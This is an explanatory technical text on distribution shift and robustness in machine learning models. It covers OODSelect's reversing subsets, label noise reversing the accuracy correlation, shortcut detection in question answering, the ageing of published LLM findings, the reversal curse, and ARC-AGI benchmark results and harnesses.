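BOSS, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, covers five tasks: sentiment, toxic comments, natural language inference, finding names in text and answering questions about a passage. Each task has one large in-distribution dataset and three OOD datasets, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). For sentiment, the in-distribution data are Amazon reviews. Another survey, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), reports that BOSS showed positive correlations between in-distribution and OOD performance, as Miller and colleagues had found for images.

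### The case that harmful shortcuts are rare

Thousands of models with very different designs, which could have learned different shortcuts, lie on a rising line. If models often relied on harmful shortcuts, the line should slope downwards. In the review example, models that relied more on the exclamation mark would do better on the training site and worse on the test site.

Many of the shifts behind these lines were also natural, such as photographs from new places or later years. The clearest reversals come from data that researchers built to break a particular shortcut, such as HANS and the coloured digits. The DomainBed results fit this view too, since no special training method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. On this view, a developer who wants a robust model would aim for the highest in-distribution accuracy, though Miller and colleagues left open whether this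 is the only way, or the best way, to improve OOD accuracy.

However, the line can rise even when models rely on shortcuts, because its direction depends only on how the models compare with each other. If they all relied on the same shortcut to the same extent, they would all lose accuracy on the OOD data, which would lower the line without reversing its slope.

The average over an OOD test set can also conceal a reversal within it. Suppose that 80% of the items are ordinary and 20% contradict a shortcut:

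| | Ordinary items (80%) | Shortcut-breaking items (20%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 50% | 70.0% |
| Model B | 87% | 30% | 75.6% |

Model B scores 12 points higher on the ordinary items but 20 points lower on the items that contradict the shortcut. Its overall score is therefore higher, which makes it look more robust, as long as the contradicting items make up less than 12/32, or 37.5%, of the test. Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem, but only if someone had already sorted the items by whether they contradict the shortcut.

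### Searching for the items where the line reverses

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such items without naming a shortcut in advance. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train many models on the in-distribution data. Record each model's in-distribution accuracy and which OOD items it gets right.
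2. Choose a subset size S, and give each OOD item j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   corr(in-distribution accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²,

   where the correlation is taken across models and uses probit-transformed accuracies. The second term keeps the total weight close to S.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

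The search favours items that the models with lower in-distribution accuracy tend to get right and the others tend to get wrong.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied it to six datasets. Only CivilComments, the collection of online comments, consists of text, and the models for it range from BERT to GPT-2. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Camelyon appears twice because two hospitals served as separate OOD sets. The last column uses the models' ranks instead of their accuracies, so a few unusual models have less influence on it.

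| Dataset | OOD items | Largest reversing subset | Correlation, all items | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (text) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 (tissue) | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 (tissue) | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
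| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The largest CivilComments subset on which the correlation reverses could be somewhat bigger than 25,000, because the next size tested was 50,000, where the correlation was back to 0.98.

### Could the subsets be products of chance?

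A search through thousands of items will find some on which the better models do worse by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select the items, 20% to choose the settings and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. A coincidence limited to the first group would not reappear in the last. For the X-rays, the reversal also appeared, though more weakly, when the selection and test models came from different design families.

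Random subsets of the same size gave a different result. In CivilComments, the correlation for 25,000 random comments was 0.98, the same as for the full set. Independently selected subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than expected by chance.

The researchers say their conclusions hold when they use ranks, but the table supports this for only five of the seven OOD sets. The rank correlation in the subset is positive for PACS and Camelyon's hospital 5, so the apparent reversal there may depend on a minority of models.

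The reversal could also come from mislabelled items rather than a shortcut. A model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong, and this will happen more often to better models. To rule out noisy or very difficult items as the cause, Salaudeen and colleagues examined the items that models most often got wrong, and found correlations mostly near zero. But for up to 5,000 comments the correlation was exactly zero, presumably because no model got any of them right. This comparison would miss mislabelled items on which weaker models agree with the wrong label and stronger models do not.

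The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem. Suppose accuracy on 100 selected items falls steadily from 60% to 40% as in-distribution accuracy rises, while every model gets 90% of another 400 items right. Accuracy on all 500 then falls from 84% to 80%, and its correlation with in-distribution accuracy is close to −1, although only a fifth of the items cause the drop. The 47% for CivilComments is therefore the size of a subset in which the reversal outweighs the usual trend, not the share of comments on which a shortcut misleads the models.

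The X-rays give some evidence of what the selected items have in common. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset than in the full OOD set (68% compared with 61%). The share of X-rays with no finding was almost the same (39% and 38%), so the search had not simply picked out one label.

These results show that the correlation can be strongly positive across a whole test but reversed in a large part of it. They do not show how often shortcuts cause such reversals. The reversals may also not occur in models that were not trained on the in-distribution dataset. When Salaudeen and colleagues gave the image tasks to vision-language models without further training, the correlations on the selected items were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because both parts of each dataset may have been unfamiliar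 to these models, or both may have been in their pretraining data. The same uncertainty applies to current large language models that answer from a prompt.

### When noise reverses the line

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy across a whole OOD test set. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. With clean labels, in-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together. With a label-noise rate of 50%, the correlation was negative among models that fitted every training example, including the wrong labels, and positive but weaker among models that stopped short of a perfect fit. On coloured digits, the correlation was also positive at low levels of noise and negative at high levels. In these datasets, the relationship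 reversed only when the training data had both label noise and a spurious correlation.

To fit a wrong label, a model has to use something other than the features that determine the right answer. It can give small weights to many irrelevant features, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. These weights may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift that moves many of the features in an unfavourable direction can change the model's answer.

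Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier that answers yes when its score is positive. The shift changes only the nuisance features, so the right answers stay the same. Let

- m be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses;
- τ and M be the smallest and largest sizes of its weights on them;
- γ be how far the shift moves these features against the classifier on average, with larger weights counting for more;
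- σ be the spread of the shift in each feature;
- C be the largest score of any input before the shift.

If C is no more than τγm, an input with a positive score before the shift gets a "no" afterwards with probability at least

1 − exp( −m · (τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²) ).

For example, if τ and M are 0.1, γ is 0.5, and σ and C are 1, the guaranteed error rate on these inputs is 12% with 25 nuisance features, 89% with 50 and more than 99.9% with 100. The rate rises because the effects of many small weights add up.

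In simulations with a linear classifier, larger training sets always raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy when some labels were wrong. At a fixed error rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

None of these experiments used text. But the conditions could arise when a developer fine-tunes a language model on a small dataset with unreliable labels, since BERT fitted nearly every MultiNLI example when Sagawa and colleagues trained it for long enough.

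### Does success on one OOD test predict success on another?

If in-distribution accuracy is an unreliable guide, a developer might instead judge a model's general robustness by testing it on one OOD dataset. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) asked whether results on one OOD dataset carry over to others. They fine-tuned eight open models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MultiNLI, then tested them on seven other inference datasets, including HANS. They left out pairs labelled "neutral", so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

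After fine-tuning on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but only 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs often differ in meaning despite sharing most of their words. No model did well on every test set, although at least one did well on each.

Scores on different OOD sets tend to rise together simply because fine-tuning improves the model overall. Boglioni and colleagues removed this effect by measuring accuracy at many points during fine-tuning. At each point t, they calculated the residual

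eₜ = OOD accuracyₜ − f(in-distribution accuracyₜ),

where f is a curve fitted to that model's results on that test set. This is effective robustness again, with a curve in place of the line. If the curves predict 60% on HANS and 65% on PAWS, and the model scores 66% and 61%, its residuals are +6 and −4. The correlation between two test sets' residuals shows whether the model does unexpectedly well on both at the same time.

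The correlations between residuals showed no general pattern. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, the correlation between the HANS and PAWS residuals was 0.84 for SmolLM 3B but −0.49 for OLMo2 32B, although both datasets penalise reliance on word overlap. The HANS residuals correlated more consistently with those for ANLI, the dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. This correlation was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and training set, and about zero in the other.

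Boglioni and colleagues also suggest that generalisation is more stable in newer models, because they found higher correlations on average for SmolLM 3B than for the older OPT 2.7B. When averaged, their published correlations are higher for SmolLM after fine-tuning on MultiNLI (0.61 compared with 0.02), but not after fine-tuning on SNLI (0.12 compared with 0.14).

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Several models scored close to 50% on HANS and PAWS, where small changes in accuracy mean little. A model that drifts towards answering "yes" during fine-tuning would also gain on test sets with many entailed pairs and lose on those with few. Even so, the results are a good reason not to judge robustness from a single OOD test set.

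### Do OOD tests detect known shortcuts?

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, compared OOD scores with a direct measure of shortcut use. They studied models trained on SQuAD to pick out the answer to a question from a passage. Five were among the most downloaded models of their kind, and the researchers trained the others themselves.

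Earlier work had identified five shortcuts that question-answering models use, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, Štefánik and colleagues split SQuAD's own test questions into those where it gives the right answer and those where it doesn't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second. For example, a model that scores 90% on the first group and 81% on the second has a relative drop of 10%.

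They then ranked the models by average reliance on the shortcuts and by accuracy on each test set. They compared two rankings at a time using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Test set | τ with the shortcut ranking | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
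| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 62% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 54% |

Three of the OOD sets ranked the models slightly better than the in-distribution test did, but with so few models these small differences may not be reliable. The other two were much worse. No test set ranked the models well for every shortcut, and for a shortcut based on answer length, the highest τ was only 0.29.

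The model with the highest score on a test set may not be the most robust, even when τ is high. NewsQA agreed well with the shortcut ranking overall, but the top-scoring model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could still rely 23% more on shortcuts than the most robust model.

One reason for such failures is that the OOD datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each OOD dataset and measured its reliance on the shortcuts by the drop in its accuracy. The average drop was 15.3% after training on TriviaQA and 16.2% after SearchQA, compared with 3.2% after SQuAD. Although TriviaQA was the best dataset for ranking models by their reliance on shortcuts, it was therefore one of the worst for training a model to avoid them. If a shortcut works in both the training data and the OOD test, a model can use it to score well on both, much as annotation artefacts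 helped a classifier on genres of MultiNLI that it had never seen.

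## Newer models: old failures tested again, and the ARC puzzles

Many of the failures described so far were found in models that developers have since replaced. Repeating the old tests is the most direct way to find out whether newer models share these failures. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeats the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. Queen and Zou, both at Stanford, posted their results online on 2 November 2026, without peer review.

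### Fifty findings, twenty models

Queen and Zou tested 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they used the same set-up with every model and compared the size of the effect with that in the original paper. A relative effect of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was in the paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. They fitted a trend line to the relative effects by model release date. A finding counts as expired if the line had fallen to 0.2 or below by 30 September 2026.

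For example, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums was about 60 points lower in base 9 than in base 10. If that gap is taken as the effect, the finding expires when the trend in the gap falls to 12 points. The effect may therefore still be measurable after the finding expires, and Queen and Zou point out that it can remain strong in individual models.

Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had become stronger. The expired findings lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*, which relays a report in Nature. A tendency to overcomplicate simple mathematics problems faded within about six weeks, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

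Several of the findings bear on distribution shift:

| Finding | Connection with distribution shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models miscount the letters in a word | simple rule, but a rare task in ordinary text | expired |
| Models fail at arithmetic in other bases | redefined rule | expired |
| Models can't reverse a fact they have learned (the reversal curse) | known fact, unfamiliar order | weakened |
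| Models fail on two-hop questions, which combine two facts | known facts, new combination | weakened |
| Models acting as judges prefer longer answers | possible shortcut from preference data | weakened |
| Models acting as judges prefer their own answers | possible reliance on familiar style | strengthened |

The findings that no longer hold for newer models are mostly failures at tasks with a right answer, while those that persisted or grew stronger mostly concern preferences and judgement. One would expect this if developers train models on tasks whose answers they can check. A judge's preference for long answers is harder to remove with such training, because length sometimes does indicate a better answer.

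*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 studies, also concludes that findings age at different rates. A ranking of models can be out of date after one new release, but a finding about whether students trust AI may stay informative for much longer. In one of the audited studies, the newest model was already about 287 days old when the journal accepted the paper. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a paper from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

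### What an expired finding leaves open

Repeating a test seriously weakens it as evidence about unfamiliar data, because the test itself becomes familiar. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, so the prompts and examples had often been public for years before developers trained the newest models. Asking how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" became a popular joke about language models, and a model could now answer from memory. Developers also had good reason to work on well-known failures.

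An old failure may also return when the task gets harder. Suppose a newer model adds two-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time in base 10 and 95% of the time in base 9. The gap is only 4 points, so the old finding would no longer hold. But if errors occur independently in each column, accuracy on sixteen-digit numbers would be 92% (0.99⁸) in base 10 and 66% (0.95⁸) in base 9, a gap of 26 points. The *PLSemanticsBench* results followed this pattern, with swapped operators lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy much more on long programs than on short ones.

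### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B". Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the invented sentence "Mara Ellison is the designer of the Corvane Bridge". The model can then answer "Who is Mara Ellison?" but not "Who designed the Corvane Bridge?". The fact and the evidence for it stay the same while the word order changes, so this is a covariate shift.

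The failure is surprising because the two directions are linked by Bayes' rule:

P(name|description) = P(description|name) · P(name) / P(description)

A model that respected this rule would give the name a higher probability after learning the description. Transfer is also plausible because people state facts in both orders, so a text that contains one order makes the other more likely to appear elsewhere. But next-word training on the sentence about Ellison only rewards the model for predicting the bridge after the name, and does not directly adjust what the model predicts after the bridge.

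Newer models may show a weaker reversal curse without having learned to reverse facts. A larger collection of text is more likely to state a fact about a real person in both orders, and a model could learn each order separately. Researchers can use invented facts to tell whether a model has learned to reverse them. If they supply the only sentence about the made-up Corvane Bridge, they know that the model has never seen its reverse.

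### ARC-AGI-2: a new rule in every task

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puzzles require a different rule in each task, which is meant to prevent a model from succeeding through familiarity. A foundation called ARC Prize runs the tests. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

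A simplified, invented task gives an idea of what ARC-AGI-2 requires:

1. The top of the first grid contains a key with three small shapes. The one with a single hole is red, the one with two holes is blue and the one with three holes is green.
2. Below the key are several larger grey shapes of various outlines, each with one, two or three holes.
3. In the second grid, every grey shape has taken the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes.
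4. The next pair follows the same rule, but its key gives a single hole the colour yellow.

A solver who learned from the first pair that one hole means red would get the second pair wrong. The colours' meanings are temporary and depend on the key, much like those of the redefined words and operators in the earlier tests. The solver also has to discover that size and outline are irrelevant.

Two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. This shows that people can solve every task without special training, but a typical person might not solve them all, since a task that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify.

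In the foundation's 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Contest entries have a budget of about $50 of computing for 120 tasks, so the score is weak evidence of what the largest commercial models could do.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with simple two-dimensional games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by playing what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and later levels require a deeper understanding of its rules. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize used only the games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt.

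The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level, a model that needs 20 scores 25% on that level and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to model actions penalises a model that tries actions at random until something works. Later levels count for more in the total.

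The highest score by a leading model at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark. ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as a person. Under that limit, a completed level earns at least 1/25, or 4%, so a model with a total of 0.50% completed levels carrying at most an eighth of the weight. The low scores therefore came mainly from failing to finish levels rather than from finishing them inefficiently.

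Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $26,000. A model could get this score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than a person, or by playing perfectly on some levels and failing others.

By late November 2026, the user-vote ranking in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) included newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, so 62.7% may no longer be the best result.

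#### The software around the model

A language model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness describes the current state of the game, passes on the model's chosen action and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement featured the higher figure. Because the score for each level can't exceed 1, an average of 99.9% requires a model to finish almost every level in about as few actions as a person.

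OpenAI had already found a large effect of this kind with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of the model with two changes. The model kept its earlier reasoning from one action to the next, and compaction replaced the record of play with a shorter version when it grew too long. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

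The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so its training data can't account for the difference. Some of the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came from models losing track of what they had already discovered, rather than failing to work out an unfamiliar rule.

### Wider coverage or better generalisation?

There are two main explanations for a newer model's higher score on an old test. Its training data may now include material like the test, in which case the distribution shift has shrunk. Or the model may have become better at dealing with unfamiliar material. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the score alone can't distinguish them:

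| | Share of test items similar to training data | Accuracy on those items | Accuracy on the other items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 95% | 30% | 43% |
| Newer model with wider coverage | 80% | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| Newer model that generalises better | 20% | 95% | 79% | 82% |

The two newer models have the same overall accuracy. On a test with only unfamiliar items, the first would score 30% and the second 79%.

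Hidden test sets are one way to approach such a test. ARC Prize took the Astra scores from a set of games that it does not publish. The set is only semi-private, because the foundation has to send the games to a developer's servers to test a commercial model. But scores on it are much better evidence than scores on the public games, which anyone can prepare for. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a copy of the foundation's public-set results from May 2026, lists an entry whose harness was built with as much human intelligence as possible. The entry scored 95.3%, compared with 5.2% for a general-purpose agent with memory and tools for running code. A contestant also told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

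Hidden games still have the same designers and format as the public ones. Once the public games were available, a developer could have trained a model on them, or on thousands of similar games it had generated. A high score on the hidden set would then show that the model can discover new rules within a familiar kind of game. That is real generalisation, but across a smaller shift than models faced in March.

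Newly written variants of a task can also be used to test models, especially if a program generates them at random. Some tasks have so many versions that training data can contain only a tiny fraction of them. For example, there are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) substitution ciphers for the English alphabet. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used shift ciphers and reported that widely used models struggled when the researchers controlled for contamination, meaning test material in the training data. However, there are only 25 shift ciphers, so a model may have practised all of them, in which case only the text is new.

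*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) drew the rules themselves at random. Each rule was a small machine with three states that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. One accepts a string if the number of a's is a multiple of three, so it accepts "abaa" and rejects "aab". The models had to infer the rule from examples in the prompt, and they did worse than simple programs that only count short runs of symbols. There are 78,786 of these machines, few enough that training data could in principle include them all, but choosing at random at least avoids favouring the famous ones. Both studies date from 2025, and their results may well be out of date too. But researchers can repeat them on newer models with fresh samples, which they can't do with a fixed list of questions.

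The most decisive evidence would come from testing models whose training data is known. A developer could train one version of a model with puzzle games in its data and another without, then compare them on ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can do this only with small models, or by fine-tuning larger ones on invented material.

The small-model experiments also suggest that the two explanations overlap. When Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on a wide enough range of linear rules, the models also did well on rules they had never seen. Training on many different games could likewise give a model a general method for exploring new ones.

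Results on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence of better generalisation than the improvements in letter counting and arithmetic in other bases. Astra is unlikely to have memorised answers to the ARC-AGI-3 games, because they were unpublished and a player has to discover the rules by acting, though practice on similar games could still have helped. The tests of letter counting and arithmetic had been public for years, so wider coverage in the training data could explain much of the improvement on them.
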